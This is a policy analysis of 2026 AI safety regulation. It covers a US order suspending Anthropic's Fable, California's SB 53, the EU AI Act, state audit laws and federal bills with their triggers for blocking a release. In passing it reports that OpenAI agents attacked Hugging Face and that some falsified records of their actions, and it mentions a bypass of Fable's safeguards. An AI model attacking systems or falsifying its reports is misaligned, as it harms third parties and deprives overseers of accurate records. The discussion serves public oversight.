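A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official pointed to the order's ban on mandatory licensing and described all testing as voluntary. The official's account accurately describes the order and OpenAI's legal position, but it doesn't fit Fable, which needed a licence. It is also hard to reconcile with another official's statement in June that any model at Mythos's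 level or above would have to go through the administration.

Just Security's essay on the order takes a more favourable view of its design. It considers a benchmark for hacking a sound basis for a legal threshold, because success is easy to verify. The essay regrets only that the order stopped short of making the review binding, since a voluntary programme cannot reach a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. (Its author works for a New York University centre whose director had proposed drug-style approval of AI models.)

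The UK's tests on simulated networks support this reading as far as measuring ability goes. But nobody disputed Fable's underlying ability. The dispute was over how much a way round its safeguards mattered, and the order's benchmark does not measure that. Anthropic has noted that no developer can prevent every such bypass, and that recalling models over minor ones would stop nearly all releases. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google it began drafting a scale that scores a bypass by four things:

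- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

A binding review would need something like this scale as well as the NSA's benchmark. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first item, based on Anthropic's evidence.

### Reasons and milder alternatives

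The government did a poor job of justifying the programme to the public. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no reason for the restriction, and the public learned the government's case from a social media post and unnamed officials. Some secrecy was reasonable, because publishing the test questions would let developers train on them and describing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the government could have published the general threshold, the standard for safeguards, the time limits and the name of whoever decides without revealing test questions or flaws. The four members of Congress offered to hear the sensitive parts in a classified meeting. The accord that the companies signed in September did have a public text.

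Least infringement is harder to judge for Fable, because the government maintains that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw. Even if Anthropic did refuse, Lutnick could have ordered it to block the technique by a set date, which would not have affected people using Fable for translation or medical research. His order instead cut off allied governments and hospitals, as well as Anthropic's own foreign researchers, who might have helped fix the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, American criminals would have kept access. And if other public models could do what Amazon demonstrated, removing Fable prevented very little of that harm. The best argument for the shutdown is that officials could not know on the first day how much further the technique would go. That could justify a pause of a few days, but not 18 days without published reasons.

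The GPT-5.6 restriction was milder. It affected a product that few people yet depended on, lasted 13 days, and resembled the limited release that Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview. But approving customers one by one required officials to choose between businesses, which a delay for further testing would not have required.

### What an open legal duty would have changed

A statute with a fixed review period might have spared both companies most of the disruption. OpenAI had shown its model to the government for a month, and Anthropic had spent weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with American and British officials. The government therefore had time to review both models, but nothing obliged it to reach a decision by the launch date. A deadline like the one in the 1938 drug law, even one of 30 days, would have let companies plan and made the government state its objections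 while the companies could still address them.

Amazon reported the flaw in Fable after the launch, so a review beforehand would not have caught it. A law would also need an emergency power to restrict a model already in use. Legislators could require the government to give written reasons, choose the least burdensome measure that would work, and let any order expire unless an independent body renewed it. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it switched Fable off. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

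An open duty could still restrict the industry more in total than informal pressure, which delayed two releases by a combined 31 days. If companies launched ten covered models a year and each had to wait 30 days, a statute would cause 300 days of delay a year, though much less if the reviews ran alongside the companies' own tests. Informal pressure can also end quickly once officials are satisfied, while a statutory procedure tends to outlast the problem that led to it.

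Informal pressure also does harm beyond the days lost. Companies that cannot predict a decision may release less than the government would have allowed. They may also tell officials less about their models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the Fable order. The pressure falls most heavily on companies that want federal contracts or a smooth share sale, whether or not their models are the most dangerous. An open duty would probably have restricted Fable's users much less and OpenAI's customers about as much, while binding some developers whom the government left alone in 2026. Congress would also have to bar the Commerce Department from using export letters for the same purpose, or a company could pass the review and still receive a letter the week after its launch.

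## AI safety laws in California, other US states and the European Union

California's law on frontier models had been in effect for almost six months when the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic in June 2026. The law gave nobody the power to stop a release. California had considered a much stronger bill in 2024 but chose to require information instead. The European Union (EU) went further and required developers to test their largest models and reduce the risks.

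### The bill that California vetoed

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. (100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need about twelve days.) The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. It also required them to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.

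Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to be based on evidence, and asked a group of academics to advise him. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

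A year later Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the focus on large models was probably not Newsom's decisive objection to the earlier bill. The duties changed much more. According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, the law has no "kill switch" and no compulsory outside audits, which earlier proposals contained. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the new bill also became weaker after industry lobbying.

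### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

- They publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside testers, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.
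- With each new model they publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the part that outsiders played.
- They review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

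A smaller developer with a model above the threshold only has to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

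According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its framework. SB 53 required it only to publish the change and the reasons for it.

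Vague wording in a company's safety framework also protects the company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken the law.

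The definition of an incident is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the category most likely to apply was deception of the developer, since some agents had falsified records of their actions. But deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a company could dispute. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has a wider definition that would make any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights reportable.

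SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of a law. It gives little protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

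### The evidence dilemma

Newsom's advisers published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended an approach it called "trust but verify" that SB 53 follows in part. The reasoning starts from what AI policy researchers call the evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early, on thin evidence, may impose rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but if they wait for better evidence, the public may be unprotected when harm comes. A law that mainly collects information is meant to provide better evidence while legislators wait.

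Suppose a strict rule has an even chance of working. It prevents a net 30 units of harm a year if it works and causes 10 units a year if it fails. Legislators seldom revisit laws, so whatever they enact stays in force for the rest of a ten-year period.

| Policy | Expected gain over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Strict rule now, never reviewed | 100 |
| A year of disclosure that settles whether the rule works, then the rule only if it does | 135 |
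| A year of disclosure that settles nothing, then the rule anyway | 90 |
| Strict rule now, repealed after a year if it fails | 145 |

Starting with disclosure is better than a permanent rule if disclosure has more than about a 22 per cent chance of settling the question. That chance is not hard to reach, but somebody has to collect the right information. The advantage disappears if a working rule would have prevented more than 100 units of harm in the first year alone. The strict rule with an expiry date, in the last row, does best because the dilemma depends on bad rules being hard to remove, and an expiry date avoids much of that difficulty. This depends on a year of experience showing whether the rule works and on legislators letting a failed rule lapse.

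Critics of SB 53 doubted that lawmakers needed to wait for much more evidence. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued against making the law a national standard because transparency alone is not enough. The group quoted the California report's finding that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown within months of the report's first draft. It also noted that several companies had found people using their models for cyberattacks that year.

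In November, a year after the law passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*. They report that some risks that had been hypothetical are now documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They still defend SB 53 as a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They write that California needs better evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that might automate AI research. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the work on the California report and has since joined Anthropic, so they are not neutral, which makes their list of what is missing more persuasive.

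They describe the approach as letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify the claims. SB 53 does much more to let companies design their practices than to verify their claims. It gives no agency the power to inspect a model, rerun a company's test or send in an auditor. A company's framework only has to describe its approach to using outside testers.

### The European Union's duties

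The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. Under Article 55 it must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer in Europe can therefore break the law by testing too little even if it did all the testing it promised, whereas one in California breaks the law by departing from its own framework.

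The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so Meta has to demonstrate its compliance in another way. The code names four dangers that signatories must always consider:

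- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also generally expects companies to use outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company can find nobody qualified. But signatories define and justify their own acceptable level of risk, so the European system is more like California's than the wording of Article 55 of the AI Act suggests.

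Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, and its investigations of large technology companies usually take much longer, so it is too early to judge how strictly it will use that power.

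Another part of the EU's AI Act illustrates the other side of the evidence dilemma, the risk of setting requirements too early. Its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose postponing the duties for the largest models, perhaps because a code of practice for them already existed.

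*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most demanding bills in US states have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, suggests that the narrower American approach may be more sustainable. A narrower law is less likely to need postponing, but it also requires less of companies beyond what they would have done anyway.

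### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature at first went further than California's, passing a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor signed the act in December 2025, and amendments brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its own act in July 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports a projection that the number of models above this threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covered few models in 2025 could cover many ordinary ones within a few years. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the threshold.

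| Law | In force | Main duty beyond a framework | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | January 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | Report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Test models and reduce the risks | 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million |

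Illinois mainly adds an audit, which Fortune (2026) describes as a review of whether a developer complies with its own policies. Ontario's surgical checklist rule had no such check. The gap in Anthropic's misuse classifier was found eleven months after it opened, and an auditor could have found it sooner if the framework promised such a filter and the auditor tested it. But if a company's framework promises little, an audit can only confirm that the company kept those few promises.

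Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. An Anthropic official said its requirements mirrored the safety testing that leading companies already did voluntarily, according to a report republished by SoylentNews. If he is right, the audits will improve safety mainly by showing whether these companies do what they say, and by covering any large developer that does less.

Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. But the audits apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they would at most raise the price startups pay for models. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, complained of "untested auditors" and a regime that was "all liability and no standards".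 His objection is more serious, because the EU had to propose postponing its high-risk rules for a similar reason.

California's September 2026 laws will require auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register, keep their records for ten years and avoid judging their own earlier work, according to Mondaq. Auditors may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous year. Registration was to become compulsory in January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin, but Newsom's executive order brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing certified auditors inside frontier companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", CBS News reports. The laws still let companies choose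 whether to have an audit.

### Massachusetts and the split between Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill containing what the Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) calls guardrails against catastrophes. The bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of their models every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators would examine the models themselves, whereas auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own framework.

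The four-month interval is reasonable. If the time horizons that METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about twofold in four months and tenfold in a year, so a yearly audit would mostly describe models that had already been surpassed. But a requirement to assess catastrophic risk in general would also cover deception and resistance to control, for which evaluators can report findings but cannot yet apply a pass mark.

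*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Massachusetts proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. OpenAI and Google oppose it, and Anthropic supports it. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois law after opposing similar earlier efforts. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI saw the Illinois law as a way for a few large states to set a national standard, which a Massachusetts law with its own requirements would undermine. OpenAI supports a federal bill that would place outside evaluators inside laboratories, so it seems to object less to the evaluators than to one state requiring them alone.

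Anthropic's position fits its argument that a careful company needs rules that bind its rivals too. A four-month cycle would also change Anthropic's routine only slightly, because it already publishes regular risk reports and has let METR review parts of one.

The proposal may fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 without any provisions on frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the versions since 30 July and had not agreed by 3 December. The chairman of the House budget committee said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills under negotiation, though his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The proposal will lapse unless both chambers pass a common text containing the provisions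 by 5 January 2027.

Like the federal review, independent evaluation would need consequences for a bad result. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a profile of a former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta, also raises the questions of who licenses the auditors and who pays them. An evaluator that the developer hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. A state could reduce that incentive by assigning evaluators itself and charging the companies.

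### Whether disclosure has produced the evidence

Disclosure has already influenced one stronger law. When the Illinois legislature debated audits, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI testified that three leading companies had reported, based on their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful help with building a biological weapon. As defenders of transparency had hoped, the disclosures gave legislators a reason to go further. But companies began publishing such results voluntarily, some of them before SB 53 took effect, so that law was only partly responsible. The testimony may also have overstated the findings, since several companies had said only that they could not rule out such help.

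California has not yet published any information from its incident reporting system. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Californians learned about the main failures of 2026 from the companies, outside testers and the press. A state report listing no incidents would not show that the year was safe, because the definition of an incident leaves out events such as the theft of a model's weights.

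In the formula for the gain from a mandate, the disclosures are most useful to legislators for estimating v, the share of companies that already use a measure. They show which firms have filters, outside testers and thresholds. However, the legislature wrote in SB 53 that under voluntary reporting "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Company documents are less informative about how well the measures work, because the company chooses the test and describes the result. They provide very little information about the expected harm from a disaster that has not happened.

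This evidence justifies some stronger duties. Anthropic's eleven-month gap and the dispute over OpenAI's coding model both suggest that outsiders cannot easily tell from a published framework whether a company is following it. Requiring an independent audit is a proportionate response, and company disclosures are part of the evidence for it. The evidence does not yet justify a general ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The separate Illinois bill contains such a ban, but its definitions do not explain when a risk is unreasonable, and nothing companies have published under SB 53 provides a way to decide.

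Disclosure has not ruled out stronger duties either. It would have to show that large developers test thoroughly, act on bad results and keep their promises when rivals do not, and the record so far is mixed on each. John Bailey's October comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws for the American Enterprise Institute lists as a strength that such laws hold developers to their safety commitments, but a developer can rewrite those commitments. A legislature could close that gap by delaying any change that weakens a safety framework, say for 90 days, so that a company could not drop a safeguard the week it became expensive.

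The California Department of Technology's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will give state officials a chance to fix some of these problems. Singer and colleagues want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. But the law requires the department to consider only whether to change which models and companies are covered. It doesn't require a review of the definition of an incident, which determines what events the state learns about.

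## Bills in Congress to require testing and allow a release to be blocked

The laws passed by California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure, audits and fines, and none lets officials block a model's release. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed bills that go further. The bills differ mainly in what would have to happen before the government could keep a model off the market, so they reflect different views of when compulsion is justified.

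### Five proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Government testers would attack the model's safeguards and look for dangers such as loss of control or use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, they would also have to assess harm to labour markets, which no test of a single model can measure. A developer that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that handed over its model and training data on request could release the model even after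 bad results. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system, perhaps including licences, within 360 days.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Private evaluators with a government licence would check every six months whether large developers were complying and whether their safeguards were adequate (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Attorneys general could seek court injunctions and fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this clause would make it do more harm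 than good.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of the draft into a bill on 23 July. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives larger developers more duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and reports critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years also registers, publishes a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hires an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
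- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period also hires a licensed evaluator, who judges at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough.

The FRONTIER Act treats a model's safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This comes close to writing the proportionality condition into law, but there is no agreed method for weighing benefits such as cheaper software against a small chance of an epidemic.

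The duty to hire an evaluator does not begin until a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one. The department may license an evaluator only if every part of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Judging by METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods, no evaluator could honestly promise that today. An administration that disliked the law could also keep the duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. Table saw manufacturers benefited from a similar arrangement, in which nothing changed for them until a commission acted.

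In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate Senate bill, according to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

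In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. A spokesperson told Bloomberg (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the draft represented the framework the company had published in June. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly examine these developers.

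| Proposal | Who is covered | What must be tested | Who checks | What can stop a model | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties | Energy Department | Refusal to take part | Nobody case by case, because the ban is automatic |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks | Licensed private evaluators | A breach of the law | A court, if an attorney general sues |
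| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | Catastrophic risks | Auditors and licensed evaluators | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, with court review later |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Not settled | Not settled | A finding that the model is unsafe | The government, with a right to go to court |
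| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The largest developers | Serious risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Registered private evaluators | An imminent risk to more than 50 people or of $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

### One finding under Anthropic's draft

Suppose Anthropic's draft bill were law and an outside evaluator found a simple way past a newly released model's filters. With the filters bypassed, the model breaks into simulated company networks almost every time. If the evaluator concluded on a Monday that the risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, so the department would know by Thursday.

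Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent danger that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

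The amount of damage would be fairly easy to argue. If an average break-in cost the victim $5 million, 200 break-ins would cost $1 billion. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the UK's December test was $168, so 200 runs at that price would cost the attacker about $34,000.

Imminence would be much harder to prove. The company would reply that the simulated network had no human defenders, that nobody had used the bypass against a real target, and that it was already training a better filter. The judge would have to predict what someone was about to do with the model, and a hacking test measures only its capabilities.

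Meanwhile the model could stay on sale, unless the company withdrew it. If the department needed a week to prepare its case and the judge two more weeks to rule, customers could use the model for 24 days after the evaluator's finding.

The word "imminent" would also exclude some risks that are worth preventing. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in damage during the next month. The expected damage is $1 billion, so suspending the model for that month would be worthwhile even if it cost the company and its customers $500 million. But a judge would probably not call a 2 per cent chance imminent.

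Anthropic's June framework offered legislators broader options. One would let an agency seek a remedy if a required evaluation was missing or if the agency found a "significant risk" of catastrophe, with no mention of imminence. Another would allow provisional orders that lapse unless a court upholds them, which would close the 24-day gap. The framework also includes AI that automates research and development among the dangers to test for, but Politico's account of the October draft does not list it as a ground for suspension.

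Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, since the government shut down two of its models in June with an unexplained letter. The draft would stop any other agency from suspending a model. It protects companies well from wrongful shutdowns but gives the public less protection if a needed shutdown is slow.

### The same finding under the other bills

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, government testers might have found the bypass before release and sent the developer a report. The developer could still have released the model. If the testers had missed the bypass, the bill would have helped little afterwards, since it has no standing system for reporting incidents. Daniel Ho of Stanford University has cautioned that testing before release is important but "not enough", according to Biometric Update.

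The Great American AI Act draft would have required the evaluator to file a supplementary report, and the government could have ordered another audit. But an attorney general would have had little basis for an injunction unless the company had broken one of its duties.

The FRONTIER Act would work much faster. The evaluator would again have 72 hours, but the commerce secretary could suspend the model on the day the report arrived. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and could skip this only by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as a ban on using the model for security work until the company had blocked the bypass.

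This provisional order would last for up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. A final order could then last for 90 days at a time, and each renewal would require a new finding. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until there was a final one. One official could therefore block a company's model for more than six weeks, compared with 18 days in the Fable case. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

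The bill's threshold is also lower than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on roughly the scale that Anthropic's draft uses. Under a literal reading, a model meets the threshold if the risk exists today, even if the disaster might be years away.

The FRONTIER Act would still have prevented much of what went wrong with Fable, because every order would have to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the department had published methods for making one. Congress should require the department to publish these methods, because otherwise the secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

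Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft try to prevent officials from bypassing the new procedure. The FRONTIER Act makes that procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid this requirement by giving another reason for a restriction. The June letter, for example, relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

The Senate draft would probably work more like the FRONTIER Act, with the government acting first and the company going to court afterwards. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have.

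### What should trigger a duty

These proposals use computing power, company size, a model's measured abilities or harm already done to decide when the law applies. Each can make the law apply too early or too late.

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts, so a duty based on computing power can apply before the model exists. But computing power becomes a weaker indicator of danger as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same abilities, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations this year would take 4 × 10^25 next year and fall outside the FRONTIER Act. It would take about 1.3 × 10^25 the year after, still above the line in Anthropic's June framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials must consider gains in efficiency when they review the limit, but they can only raise it.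 Hawley and Blumenthal would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A fixed limit can also become too strict as ordinary models grow past it.

Company size helps indicate who can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so it would not have applied to a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act applies its basic reporting duties to such a laboratory but exempts it from audits, however much it spends, because the higher levels cover only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by requiring developers to meet only one of the two.

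Of the possible triggers for regulation, a model's measured abilities are the closest to the danger, but a law that uses them depends on the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even hacking and weapons abilities. The objection is strong for loss of control but weaker for hacking, because the UK's testers now have a network where they can see whether a model breaks in. A trigger based on abilities would also act too late whenever evaluators failed to draw out what a model could do.

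Government intervention is hardest to dispute after an AI system has caused harm, but that is also the latest point to intervene. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. By then people might be dead, and the order could not shut down copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

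Near misses are a better trigger for renewed testing because they reveal how a model behaves outside a test before anyone has died. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and it lets officials order a new assessment after an incident. The bill would probably have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, although it doesn't define "loss of control". The attack would have fallen far short of the threshold for a suspension in Anthropic's draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused anything like $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

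The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would act earliest of all, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, and current models already do both to some degree. The bill would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

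### Whether the rules protect large firms

OpenAI has also asked for compulsory rules, and on 9 September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The requests, listed in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), include common protocols for testing and outside assessment, incident reporting, monitoring for misalignment, and written notice when a model gets round security controls. OpenAI also wanted compulsory alignment "gates", evaluations that a developer would have to complete before release. This request goes furthest beyond the evidence, because tests for deception are not yet good enough to support a legal pass mark. But less than three weeks later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in such tests, so the company was asking Congress to make its rivals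 follow something like its own practice.

Critics suspect that large companies want rules to keep competitors out. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has used the word "moat" for this. Stanciuc argues that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI's list suits firms with plenty of resources. The economic argument is that compliance costs are largely fixed. If audits and reports cost $5 million a year, they would take up 1.5 per cent of a developer's three-year budget of $1 billion, but 0.15 per cent of a budget of $10 billion.

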